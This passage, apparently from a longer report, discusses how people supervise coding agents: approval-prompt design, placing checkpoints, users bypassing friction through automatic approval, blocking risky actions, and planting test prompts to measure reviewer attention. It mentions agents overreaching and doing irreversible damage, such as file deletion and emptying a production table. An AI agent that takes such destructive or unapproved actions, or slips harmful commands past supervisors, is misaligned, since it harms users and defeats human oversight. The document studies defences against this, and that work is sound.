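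Varying the prompt's appearance would take little work, but no trial with coding agents seems to have tested it. A new colour might make a supervisor look at the prompt, but it won't show that a script with a harmless name connects to the production server. In the eye-tracking experiment, a label made reviewers look longer at code without reading it more closely. Constant changes could also slow down a careful supervisor who has learned where to find the server address. It would probably be better to keep the layout fixed and highlight what is unusual about the command, such as an address the agent hasn't used before.

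### Where to put approval points

If supervisors can't read every prompt well, a tool can ask them less often and at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has only about a 35% chance of completing ten steps without an error. Checking every step is slow, but checking only at the end may mean searching the whole history and redoing most of the work.

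One program chooses when a person should check a coding agent's work. It estimates how likely each step is to succeed and how long it takes to check the work, find an error and repeat the later steps, then picks the checkpoints that give the shortest expected time. In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried both the program's checkpoints and a single check at the end.

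Checks during the task reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check was 38% quicker on average, because people had to consider only the latest steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checks during the task and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

These results show that people will accept well-placed interruptions. They are little help in understanding complacency, because the program assumes that a person who checks a step always judges it correctly. The program also considers only lost time, which makes sense for a shopping cart that an agent can refill in a minute, but not for an orders table that it can't restore once emptied. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent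 seems.

A supervisor's check has to come before the agent acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that if an agent asks after doing something irreversible, the request is "notification rather than control". It also suggests that people are often most useful at major decisions and when something looks abnormal, but says that nobody has established the right threshold. Supervisors may misjudge where to look. Many participants in Zhou and colleagues' study thought shopping was too trivial to need many checks, although agents often failed at it.

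Asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. In Yan's experiment with an everyday assistant, people who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw 18. What a person can do at the prompt may also matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon system with two kinds of approval. In one, the person only confirms the action. In the other, the system hands the action over to the person, who can change its details or add information. If a supervisor has to fill in the server address, for example, they can't approve a wrong address without typing it themselves.

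### Friction that people bypass

People may resent most of these measures and find ways around them. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 72% of the people who had to explain their code initially called the requirement annoying or an obstacle. In *Flowcode* (2026), a programming environment designed to slow learners down in useful ways, users often skipped the explanations and edited the generated code directly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required field.

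Annoyance alone isn't a good reason to drop a measure. Of the people who fixed the bug after having to explain their code, 64% said they knew where to look only because of that requirement. It is more serious when people bypass a measure, because they can lose protection they already had. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 80 of its 290 reports of file damage to users who had turned on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A company can lock that setting, but it can't force people to think about the code they explain. In Sankaranarayanan's trial, 62% of the rejected explanations merely repeated the AI prompt or the names in the code, and a less strict grader would have accepted many of them.

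People usually reply that software should block the most consequential actions, which saves supervisors' attention for decisions that need judgement. This is right for actions the agent never needs to take. Nobody at the online shop should have to refuse a command that empties the production database, because the agent shouldn't have the password. Blocking an action is also less annoying for supervisors than asking them every day whether to allow it.

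A developer who reads 40 approval prompts a day at ten seconds each spends almost seven minutes on them. If a sandbox and a few deny rules handle 36 of these without a prompt, the developer can spend 100 seconds on each of the other four in the same total time, which is long enough to open a script and see what it connects to. If the 36 were all harmless, harmful actions would also make up ten times as large a share of the remaining prompts, so they should be easier to notice.

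But blocking doesn't work for every decision. The agent sometimes has a good reason to run `npm publish`, and whether a new log message reveals too much about a customer can't be decided by a fixed rule. Teams can write their own checks where no ready-made control exists, but the decisions left for people will still tend to be the difficult ones. A specific forcing question is most likely to be worth the annoyance for those decisions.

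Fewer prompts also make it harder to measure how well people check them. With four prompts a day for each of the eight developers, and plants still at 2%, the team would need 150 working days instead of 15 to collect 96 plants. It could raise the share of plants to 10% and finish in 30 days, but each developer would then see a false alarm every two or three days and might start looking for plants instead of harm.
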